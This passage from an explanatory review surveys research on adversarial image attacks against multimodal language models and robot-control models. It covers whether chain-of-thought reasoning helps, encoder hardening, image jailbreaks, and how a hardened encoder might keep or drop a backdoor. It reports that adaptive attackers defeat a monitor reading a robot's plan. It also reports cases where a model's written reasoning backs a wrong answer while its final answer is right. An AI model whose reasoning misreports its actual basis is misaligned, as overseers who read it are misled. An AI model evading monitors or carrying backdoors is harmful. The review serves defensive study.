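Some earlier results looked more promising. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran white-box attacks on small open models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They compared each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images when it answered directly and when it reasoned first. One attack was designed only to change the letter of the final answer. The stop-reasoning attack was also designed to make the model skip its reasoning and answer at once. The table shows accuracy on two question sets, A-OKVQA (everyday scenes) and ScienceQA (school science).

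| Model and questions | Direct answer, no attack | Direct answer, attack on answer | Reasoning first, attack on answer | Reasoning first, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 92.2% | 0.7% | 36.2% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 83.2% | 1.1% | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B), A-OKVQA | 61.4% | 0.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B), ScienceQA | 66.3% | 1.2% | 31.5% | 11.2% |
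| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 34.8% | 3.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 34.6% | 3.7% | 34.7% | 20.0% |

Reasoning gave every model some protection against the attack on the answer. The stop-reasoning attack removed between about half and nearly nine-tenths of that protection.

The table overstates the original benefit of reasoning for some models. Wang and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly with reasoning, so accuracy with reasoning was 100% before any attack. OpenFlamingo got only about a third of those questions right without reasoning, so its direct answers started at a disadvantage. LLaVA is the better test because its direct answers were right at least 83% of the time before the attack, and the benefit of reasoning was still large.

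Even for LLaVA, the protection does not necessarily mean that the model noticed or corrected a false perception. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of changing exactly the right details in the reasoning. An attacker who wants to change a single letter has a simple target when that letter comes first. The perturbation is much harder to compute when the letter follows several sentences that also change with the image. A longer chain of thought can therefore make an effective perturbation harder to find without helping the model resist it.

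The researchers also tried an attack that aimed to change both the answer and the reasoning. It did more damage than the attack on the answer alone for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, but less for MiniGPT-4. In a sample of 100 images per model, successful attacks had usually changed a detail the answer depended on, while failed ones had often changed only incidental wording.

Developers can stop a model from skipping its reasoning by forcing it to write a set amount of reasoning before it answers, as McDonald and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Using missing reasoning as a warning sign is harder. Wang and colleagues report that a simple check for it raised many false alarms, because easy pictures don't require reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar text-based attack, "Think Less", and suggest monitoring for unusually short reasoning.

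Unusually long reasoning can also be a sign of failure. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. They suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, though harder cases might also lead to both longer reasoning and more failures.

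### How reasoning carries a false premise forward

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the chains of thought changed to match the false perception. When the attack succeeded in changing the answer, the written reasoning also changed in 84% of cases for OpenFlamingo, 98% for LLaVA and 100% for MiniGPT-4, even though the attack targeted only the answer. In one example, a model mistook a panda with black eye patches for a monkey in sunglasses, and its reasoning used that mistake to explain the wrong answer.

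In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a false premise comes from text and the image is unaltered. They tested five open reasoning models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, on simple questions about counting and the positions of objects. In some tests they added a caption that pointed to a wrong answer. In others they wrote an incorrect opening for the model's chain of thought and let the model continue.

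Both changes substantially reduced accuracy. When the reasoning began wrongly, two of the models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, assigned almost no probability to the correct answer, although their overall uncertainty changed only moderately. Zhao and colleagues call such models "confidently misled".

The models were sensitive to how confidently the text was worded. Accuracy recovered when the researchers followed the wrong reasoning with "But I think", or the wrong caption with a disclaimer that it might be mistaken. Correct captions raised accuracy, and adding the same kind of disclaimer to them reduced it. The models seem to have relied on the text's wording when they could have checked its content against the picture.

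Adding an "I'm not sure" option did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues told the models to choose it when in doubt, but accuracy tended to fall. The models were also no more likely to choose it when their reasoning began with a false statement. SpaceR chose it for about 6% of ordinary questions and only about 3% of those with a false start. The other four models chose it about as often in both cases, or somewhat less often after a false start.

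Some models kept answering correctly despite the false start, but their chain of thought often still supported the wrong answer. The image had evidently influenced the final choice without correcting the written reasoning. In these cases, someone who read the reasoning to check on the model would be misled.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on examples with both correct and misleading text. The training made the models much better at resisting false captions, but it helped less when the false statement was in their own chain of thought. The researchers suspect that models tend strongly to continue reasoning they have already begun, but treat a caption as optional information. If so, a misperception is especially hard to correct, because it appears in the model's own words at the start of its reasoning.

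The commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy than the open models and often noticed that the text and the picture disagreed. They didn't always resolve the conflict correctly. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a misleading caption. The comparison is slightly less direct because the researchers could only instruct the commercial models to begin with the false reasoning, not write it for them.

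These commercial results are the best evidence here that reasoning can overcome a false premise, but the models had an accurate image to check the premise against. They would not have one if an attacker had altered the image.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the open models needed their reasoning. They suppressed it by inserting an empty thought, then compared each model's accuracy with and without reasoning on five sets of ordinary questions. In 23 of the 25 comparisons, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In the other two, it was more than five points higher without reasoning. Reasoning thus did not make the models noticeably more accurate, but it made every model more certain of its answers on the four question sets for which they report certainty. Part of that increase may be trivial, since a model can easily repeat an answer it has just written in its chain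 of thought.

### Robots that reason before they act

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) attacked three models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions, such as to put a can of tomato sauce in a basket. OpenVLA-OFT acts without reasoning, and DeepThinkVLA first writes a plan in words. RD-VLA uses latent reasoning, repeatedly refining internal vectors without writing anything down. The table shows how often each model completed its task. The random noise does not target any model. Both attacks have a perturbation budget of 8/255.

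| Camera images | No reasoning (OpenVLA-OFT) | Written reasoning (DeepThinkVLA) | Latent reasoning (RD-VLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% |
| Ten-step attack (PGD) | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

Under the PGD attack, the model with written reasoning succeeded far more often than the model without any. Under FGSM, a weaker attack that adjusts the pixels only once, the model without reasoning succeeded more often. The rankings under both attacks were the same at half the perturbation budget. The FGSM figure for RD-VLA isn't comparable with the others because the researchers computed that perturbation on DeepThinkVLA.

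If written reasoning corrected false perceptions, it would be odd for it to help against a strong attack but not a weak one. Trinh and colleagues suspect the reversal involves the part of OpenVLA-OFT that turns its internal vectors into movements, which a single-step attack may be too crude to exploit. That explanation doesn't depend on reasoning. The models also differ in training and in size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and DeepThinkVLA uses a different underlying vision-language model from the other two.

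The researchers switched off reasoning in DeepThinkVLA and left everything else the same. Under random noise, the model completed 92.7% of tasks with reasoning and 91.2% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A further test indicated that any real effect was smaller than five percentage points. They did not repeat this comparison under PGD, so their results don't show how much of the model's 32-point lead over OpenVLA-OFT came from its reasoning. A model trained to write a plan may also behave unusually when it has to act without one.

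Trinh and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning in RD-VLA by changing how many times it refined its vectors. It failed every task under PGD, whether it refined them 4, 8 or 12 times. A success rate of zero could hide small improvements, so they also measured how far the attack shifted the robot's movements relative to the size of the perturbation. This ratio stayed at about 49 in all three settings, so more latent reasoning neither reduced nor increased the error.

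Latent reasoning also failed in an example from *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). The model internally performed the equivalent of zooming in on and highlighting parts of an altered image, but this did not recover the relevant evidence, and the model answered incorrectly. This is only one example, but it fits the pattern in RD-VLA.

### A monitor that reads the robot's plan

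One clear advantage of written reasoning over latent reasoning is that a person or a program can inspect it. Trinh and colleagues tested a monitor that compares the robot's plan with its instruction. For example, if the instruction mentions tomato sauce and the plan mentions a different object, the plan looks suspicious.

The monitor's area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.996 when attackers simply tampered with the text of the plan, but fell to 0.493 against adaptive attackers, who knew how the monitor worked. In a live test, the monitor flagged 98.9% of the simple attacks but only 5.5% of the adaptive ones, slightly below the 6.3% of normal runs it flagged by mistake.

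Attackers who altered the camera image did not need to know about the monitor. The monitor's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.69 against the one-step attack, depending on the perturbation budget, and 0.46 under the strongest random noise in that test. The plan and the movements both depend on the same corrupted representation, so they tend to change together. For example, a robot that mistakes one object for another can write a sensible plan for the wrong scene and then follow it.

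Under PGD, the monitor that read only the plan flagged 4.2% of attacked runs and 3.7% of normal ones. A version that also looked for unusual movements flagged 27.7% of attacked runs and 8.5% of normal ones. Trinh and colleagues stress that no combination of the two signals raised the share of completed tasks, but none could have, because they counted every run that the monitor stopped as a failure. Stopping the robot may be the right result when the aim is to prevent harm.

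### Which comparisons isolate reasoning?

A comparison can show whether longer reasoning corrects a false perception only if it uses the same model throughout and that model has misperceived the image. The experiments meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Comparison | What differs besides reasoning | Images |
|---|---|---|
| More or less reasoning in o1 (Zaremba and colleagues) | Nothing by design | Altered, with no chosen target |
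| Reasoning first or direct answer (Wang and colleagues) | The prompt and the attacker's calculation | Altered for each model |
| Reasoning suppressed in open models (Zhao and colleagues) | An empty thought in place of the reasoning | Unaltered |
| Three robot models (Trinh and colleagues) | Size, training and architecture | Altered or noisy |
| Reasoning on or off in DeepThinkVLA (Trinh and colleagues) | Nothing by design | Random noise |
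| More or fewer latent steps in RD-VLA (Trinh and colleagues) | Nothing by design | Altered for the model |

The o1 test is the most informative about written reasoning, because the same model received the same altered images at every level. It supports at most a small benefit from reasoning. The gap between the three robot models is the least informative, even though it is by far the largest.

None of these experiments asked a model to apply a safety policy to an image that an attacker had disguised as something specific. The ETH Zurich researchers' drug test comes closer. In that test, GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong answer about the one photograph of Roaccutane with and without its thinking mode. The extra reasoning did not correct the error, but the test could not have shown whether reasoning makes such errors more frequent, because the model was already wrong every time without it.

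## Does reasoning help more when the encoder is hardened?

Longer reasoning helped o1 only slightly on Attack-Bard's altered photographs, perhaps because their representations no longer held the facts the model needed. If so, reasoning should help more in a model with a hardened encoder, which developers train on perturbed images so that its representations change less under attack. McDonald and colleagues tested this idea on models with three degrees of hardening.

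### Adversarial training

The standard way to harden a network is adversarial training, which sets an attacker against a defender:

min over θ of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for the correct answer and δ for a perturbation. L is the loss, which grows as the network's output gets further from y. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the network answers correctly despite it. Training repeats both steps on every batch of images, because the most damaging perturbation changes as the weights change.

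Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Double Visual Defense* that the repeated attacks often add five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. Progress has been slow. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% over six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*.

### A cheap method and an expensive one

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found a way to harden an existing encoder at low cost. Their method, FARE, starts from the original encoder f₀ and trains a copy f to minimise this loss:

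L(f, x) = max over |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

The new encoder learns, without labels, to give every slightly altered copy of an image the representation that the original encoder gave the clean image. Its representations of clean images also stay close to the original encoder's, so developers can put it into a finished model without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues needed only two passes through ImageNet, a large standard photo dataset, and the training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

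They then tried to make LLaVA produce one of six exact sentences, such as "Sell your stocks", with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts on the ordinary encoder, in 3 attempts on an encoder hardened at 2/255, and in none on one hardened at 4/255. Perturbations computed on a different model with the ordinary CLIP encoder cut ordinary LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, but LLaVA with the encoder hardened at 2/255 scored 115.9, about as well as on clean photographs. Attackers who target closed models depend on this kind of transfer between models, so they would need to compute their perturbations on hardened encoders too.

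Wang and colleagues suspected that brief training on ImageNet makes an encoder too specialised. They trained a CLIP-style encoder on perturbed images from the start, using nearly six billion captioned image samples, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then trained the whole vision-language model, which they call Delta2-LLaVA, on images perturbed to make it predict the wrong next word. The table compares Delta2-LLaVA with two versions of LLaVA that use other encoders. The fourth column gives accuracy on questions about text in images.

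| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Reading, clean | Reading, 8/255 | Attacker's sentence produced, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 37.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| FARE, hardened at 4/255 | 106.8 | 30.4 | 26.2% | 4.2% | 65% |
| Delta2-LLaVA, hardened at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 38.2% | 22.5% | 3.3% |

Delta2-LLaVA also has a larger encoder, so some of its advantage may come from size rather than training. The last column is based on 60 attempts per model and counts only whether the model produced the exact sentence. A model can fail to produce the sentence and still misperceive the picture. For one of the six sentences, the attack on Delta2-LLaVA never succeeded at 16/255, but the caption score fell to 42, from 114 at 4/255.

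### The hypothesis

McDonald and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Delta2-LLaVA, propose that reasoning compute improves robustness more when the attacked data is closer to the model's training data. A model that has separately learned to follow instructions and to perceive perturbed images could combine the two skills to follow a rule about a perturbed image. Without the second skill, it would have no reliable way to apply the rule. The researchers predict a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which models that start out more robust gain more from extra compute.

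A simpler explanation is that a hardened encoder preserves more information about the true object under attack, which raises the limit on what any later reasoning can recover. This explanation predicts much the same results, and these experiments can't easily separate the two because hardening changes both the training data and the information in the representation.

### A safety rule in the prompt

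The first experiment used a photograph of baseball players overlaid with an insulting refusal to answer. The researchers asked each model to describe everything in the image except the text. They used a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 to try to make the model repeat the overlaid words. In some runs, the prompt also contained a rule that text in the image must not influence the answer.

The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, using either a correct description of the picture or random tokens. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, averaged over two runs. A higher loss means the model was less likely to produce the attacker's words.

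| Model | Correct description, no rule | Correct description, rule | Random tokens, no rule | Random tokens, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 | Attack succeeded | 6.2 | Attack succeeded |
| LLaVA with FARE | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

The rise from 12.4 to 21.1 fits the hypothesis, but it depended on the researchers writing a compliant answer first, so that Delta2-LLaVA only had to stop. When the models wrote the whole reply themselves, the rule had little effect on any of them. The attack on Delta2-LLaVA was also already failing without the rule, since a loss of 12.4 corresponds to a probability of at most about 1 in 240,000.

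The experiment also provides little evidence about misperception, because the printed words were in the picture. The model's task was to read them and not repeat them, which is closer to resisting a prompt injection.

### Repeating the correct answer

In the second experiment, the researchers asked the model for one property of an object, such as the shape of a soccer ball, and the attacker tried to get a wrong answer, such as "Cube". The prompt told the model to defer to the accompanying text if it conflicted with the image. For the ball, the text said "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", and the researchers repeated this sentence K times as a simple way to add compute. They measured how many PGD steps the attacker needed, averaged over the colour, shape and texture of four objects.

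| Model | Budget | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 16/255 | Over 100 | Over 100 | Over 100 | Over 100 |

The most robust model gained the most at 64/255, and the FARE model gained more when the smaller budget kept the images closer to its training images. McDonald and colleagues predicted both results.

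But repeating the sentence doesn't make the model deliberate, because the sentence states the correct answer and the prompt includes an instruction to trust it. A parent who knew enough to write "this bottle contains poison" would not need to ask the model. The first copy of the sentence also accounts for two-thirds of Delta2-LLaVA's gain. The next four added about 12 steps, which is small compared with the standard error of 8 to 10 steps on each average.

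As a control, the researchers replaced the sentence with random tokens in two runs on one picture. The attacker still needed more steps, between 18 and 37.5 depending on the amount of text, compared with 15.5 without it. The sentence's meaning probably mattered, since the original sentence had a larger and steadier effect, but some of the gain may have come from the added text alone. In any case, an attacker can run 63 steps almost as easily as 25.

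The successful attack images are more informative than the step counts. Against ordinary LLaVA, the attack added noise and left the ball round. Against Delta2-LLaVA, it had to make the ball look like a box, and the ball looked even more like one when the prompt included the sentence. A hardened encoder can therefore force an attacker to change what people see as well as what the model perceives, which gives a user a chance to notice.

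### Chain of thought on altered photographs

The third experiment used genuine chain-of-thought reasoning on the same Attack-Bard photographs as the o1 test. The models picked a label either immediately or after describing the image in up to 500 tokens. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels, and the two larger models chose from 1,000. The last column is the gain from reasoning on altered images minus the gain on clean ones.

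| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Altered, direct | Altered, reasoning | Extra gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% | −6.0 points |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 0.0 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% | −4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% | −5.5 |

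McDonald and colleagues conclude that only hardened models benefit on altered images, because only their gains were significant at the 0.01 level. But the unhardened LLaVA gained 6.5 points (p = 0.042) and the unhardened Qwen gained 5 points (p = 0.013), so both gains would be significant at the more common 0.05 level. The researchers also didn't test whether hardened models gained more than unhardened ones. Delta2-LLaVA's gain exceeded LLaVA's by 4.5 points, or nine photographs, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly five points for that difference.

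The last column gives better support for a real effect. On altered images, all three unhardened models lost about five points of the usual benefit of reasoning, while neither hardened model lost any. But the column shows no extra protection from reasoning, which helped the hardened models only as much on altered images as on clean ones.

Reasoning also had hardly any false perception to correct. Delta2-LLaVA's direct answers were right 62.0% of the time on both sets, so the attack had no measurable effect on it. Perturbations computed on ordinary encoders, like those in Attack-Bard, have little effect on hardened ones. The encoder had prevented the misperception, and reasoning then helped choose a better label, as it ordinarily does.

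Hardening also helped much more than reasoning did. On altered photographs, Delta2-LLaVA answering directly scored 17.5 points higher than ordinary LLaVA with a chain of thought.

The altered photograph of an American coot, which ordinary LLaVA described as a swimmer, shows how a hardened encoder and more reasoning can work together. Delta2-LLaVA described the same photograph as a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose "redshank", a different bird, when it reasoned little, but "American coot" when it reasoned more.

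### Long reasoning with a hardened encoder

The LLaVA models were not built to reason at length, so McDonald and colleagues also applied FARE to InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. They forced it to write a set number of reasoning tokens, up to thousands per image, before answering. Longer reasoning significantly improved accuracy on Attack-Bard only in the version with the hardened encoder.

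Given one photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened version mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens and answered correctly. The original version mentioned the snout four times, wrote that it was absent, and answered incorrectly.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the comparison changes the encoder and keeps the language model the same. However, the test used only 200 photographs, and averaging 30 evaluations reduces the randomness in the model's answers but can't make up for the small sample. The main result also comes from an early checkpoint of just one of several hardened versions.

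Results from the other versions complicate the rich-get-richer pattern. With encoders hardened on a small budget, such as 4/255, the model started with higher accuracy on altered images but gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the available gains. If so, more robustness doesn't always make reasoning more useful. Reasoning may help most when the encoder preserves the relevant facts but the model can't yet use them without it.

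Longer reasoning may also create a weakness. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made language models less robust when attackers could see the intermediate steps.

### Which pretraining helps

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared a wider range of hardened encoders in LLaVA. The table gives average scores on two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, with and without the paper's strongest attack at 8/255. Other researchers had hardened two of the encoders, AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L, on a very large scale.

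| Encoder and hardening | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| FARE, brief fine-tuning of CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G, on images with captions, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, on images with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
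| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of the full model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Adversarial pretraining on a very large collection of captioned images worked best. Malik and colleagues argue that the captions are essential and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the encoders they hardened without captions were also trained on far less data.

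They found more conclusive evidence that the encoder has to be hardened first. When they applied adversarial training to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero under the strongest attack. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar collapse. Teaching a language model to cope with corrupted representations evidently doesn't work if the encoder has already lost the information.

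Adding a hardened encoder beside an ordinary one doesn't work either. AdvXL-G alone scored 75.6 on one captioning test under an 8/255 attack, but only 10.9 when Malik and colleagues paired it with ordinary CLIP.

Under targeted attacks, ordinary LLaVA produced the attacker's caption nearly every time. The attacks also mostly succeeded against FARE at 8/255, while the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L resisted most of them. Wang and colleagues had reported a success rate of only 1.7% against FARE at the same budget. The two teams used different target sentences and different versions of FARE, and Malik and colleagues ran the attack for twice as many steps. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker stopped early.

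Malik and colleagues also changed the text prompt, for example by telling the model that the image was adversarially perturbed. This barely helped unhardened models against the strongest attack, but it made hardened models somewhat more robust. The result supports McDonald and colleagues' view that instructions become useful once the encoder is robust. However, two of the four changes only added a random string or an unrelated sentence, so the benefit may not have come from understanding the warning.

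Attacks also changed the visual features of ordinary LLaVA more than those of the best hardened model. The average cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images was 0.53 for ordinary LLaVA and about 0.95 for the hardened model. Adding random noise to the image before the model processed it raised the figure for ordinary LLaVA to 0.71 and recovered much of its performance. This defence worked even when the attacker planned for random noise, but Malik and colleagues say it does not extend to fully informed attackers.

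### Hardening and harmful requests

Most of these experiments asked for labels or captions. The one closest to safety, by Schlarmann and colleagues, tested jailbreaks that use altered images on 40 harmful requests. Ordinary LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of them with an unaltered image and 24 with one altered at 16/255. With a FARE encoder, the count rose only from 13 to 15.

The hardened encoder removed most of the attack's effect but left the failures that occurred without any attack. Training on a safety policy is meant to reduce those failures, so the two defences should complement each other. None of these studies combined them or tested whether a hardened model could apply a safety policy to a disguised hazard.

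### The cost on ordinary images

Hardened models usually do worse when nobody is attacking. In McDonald and colleagues' test with reasoning, Delta2-LLaVA labelled 72.5% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 82.0% for ordinary LLaVA. On altered photographs, it led by 73.0% to 44.5%. If attackers alter a share p of all photographs, the two models are equally accurate when:

82.0(1 − p) + 44.5p = 72.5(1 − p) + 73.0p

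This gives p = 0.25, so the hardened model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than a quarter of the photographs. Few services face attacks on that large a share. But the calculation weights all mistakes equally, and a mistake an attacker chooses, such as labelling a dangerous drug as safe, may do far more harm than an ordinary one.

Some of the losses affect skills that protect against attacks, such as reading. In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE reduced accuracy on questions about text from 42.9% to 31.0%, while with AdvXLCLIP-L it was 39.0%. FARE also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't there. The better hardened encoders reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

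Hardening a model against small changes to individual pixels can also make it more vulnerable to other changes, such as those caused by bad weather and poor lighting. As simulated fog went from its mildest level to its most severe, caption scores fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP and by 61% with the hardened AdvXLCLIP-L. For loss of contrast, they fell by 31% and 95%.

### What hardening might do to a backdoor

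None of these studies tested a backdoored encoder, so we can only infer how hardening would affect one. FARE trains the new encoder to copy the original on clean images, and a good backdoor barely changes the outputs on those images. Whether the backdoor survives depends on whether its trigger ever appears during training.

BadVision's trigger changes pixel values by up to 8/255, but Schlarmann and colleagues searched only for perturbations of up to 4/255. Their training would therefore never include the full trigger, although it might still weaken the encoder's response to it. With a larger limit, PGD might find the trigger, and the training would then work against it. But BadVision also trains the encoder to ignore patterns that resemble the trigger, which could make the trigger hard for PGD to find. PGD would have practically no chance of finding a backdoor that requires a valid digital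 signature.

FARE could even preserve some backdoors. If the trigger is a visible sticker and a few of the training images happen to contain it, FARE would train the new encoder to reproduce the backdoored encoder's false representation of those images.

Developers who train a hardened encoder from scratch don't inherit anyone else's backdoor, though poisoned training data could still introduce one. Few can afford this, and the rest would have to download a hardened encoder and trust its publisher. A dishonest publisher could in principle supply an encoder that resists other attackers' perturbations but not the publisher's own.

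## Does the model look again when it says it does?

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait, let me check the image again" partway through their reasoning. If they then looked at the image again, they might catch a misperception that ordinary reasoning would carry forward. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such phrases in 93% and 97% of the chains of thought from two Qwen3-VL "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length. Such a phrase may not change what the model does next, and its effect depends partly on whether the model has a tool for handling images.

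### Stored tokens and fresh crops

Without a tool, the model can only go back to the visual tokens it already has. Each time the language model writes a token, its attention layers give every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. Writing "let me check" might raise the weights on the visual tokens, but it doesn't change those tokens or run the encoder again.

With a tool, the model can have part of the image encoded again. *Walk the Talk* (2026) reproduces a typical tool description, in which the model gives the number of an image and the corners of a box, then receives the cropped region as a new image in the next turn. *Reliable Thinking with Images* (2026) credits OpenAI's o3 with popularising this approach. The crop is encoded from the pixels, so the limit on what reasoning can recover from the original z doesn't apply to it.

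Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, measured how much each kind of second look helps when nobody has tampered with the image. They collected questions about small details that three open models got wrong from a shrunken image but right after receiving a sharp close-up. They then tried simpler kinds of help on the same questions, using random regions as a control. For images shrunk to a seventeenth of their pixels, reusing stored visual tokens alone fixed 4% to 19% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging the same blurry pixels and encoding them again fixed 47% to 73%, although this only gave the region more tokens and added no information about the scene.

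These figures come from tests in which the researchers supplied the correct region. When the models chose the region themselves, it covered the relevant detail for only 19% to 62% of questions.

### Swapping the image

Shi and colleagues tested whether a model's promise to check the image leads it to use its visual tokens. In their method, VisualSwap, a model reasons about image A and reaches an answer. The researchers then replace A with a similar image B, add a sentence in which the model promises to check the figure again for mistakes, and let it continue:

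first reasoning = R(f(A), question)

continuation = R(f(B), question, first reasoning, "let me check")

The researchers made 800 pairs of images, A and B, from four benchmarks of mathematical and expert-level problems. The images in each pair differ in a detail that changes the correct answer, such as an angle of 60° in one diagram and 50° in the other. The model encodes B from scratch, so nothing remains of A except what the model wrote about it.

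All 15 models scored lower after the swap than when they received B alone, by between 18 and 60 percentage points. Thinking models usually lost more than their "instruct" counterparts, which have less training in long reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL lost 48.3 points and the instruct version lost 17.9. The table shows accuracy on B for the two sizes the researchers studied most closely. In the last column, the user sent a separate message asking the model to check.

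| Model | B alone | After swap, model's own phrase | After swap, user's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The mistakes suggest that the models were following their earlier text. The largest thinking model got 80 questions wrong both before and after the swap, and it made the same error both times on 72 of them.

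Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The models found A and B about equally hard when given each separately, and five volunteers spotted every relevant difference in the pairs they checked. Results were similar across ten wordings of the phrase, and also when the researchers swapped the image where the thinking models had written such a phrase themselves. Even when the new image was unrelated to the original, the largest thinking model noticed the change only 35.6% of the time, compared with 98.3% after a user's instruction.

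On MathVista, the largest thinking model's score also fell as the researchers kept more of its earlier reasoning, from 75.0% with the first quarter to 53.5% with half and 29.5% with all of it. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the length of the text, but the later parts also bring the model closer to a stated answer, so it has more to retract.

### Why the user's instruction works

The models could use the new image, since a short instruction from the user restored most of their accuracy. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. In one middle layer of the largest thinking model, a score for attention to the image rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own phrase, and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's instruction.

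The second rise is about twice as large, but mostly because the score started lower. In another layer, the two scores ended at 1.20 and 1.21. The starting scores should also have been similar, because the text before the request was meant to be the same in both cases. The size of the rise is therefore weak evidence about what caused the recovery.

An intervention gives better evidence. When the researchers doubled the attention weights on the visual tokens, the smaller thinking model's accuracy after the swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is more than half the gain from the user's instruction, so a lack of attention to the image probably explains much of the failure.

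The instruction's form and content both contributed. Inserting only the markers for a new user turn raised the largest thinking model's accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9%. Inserting a strange but meaningful warning into the model's own reply, about an "image hash mismatch" that required re-inspection, raised it to 47.8%. With a real instruction in a separate turn, the model reached 85.4%.

The researchers could not run the full test on closed models because their interfaces don't let outsiders edit a reply in progress. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 86.1%, close to its usual 88.5%, when a user sent the new image in a message and asked it to check.

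### Describing images that aren't there

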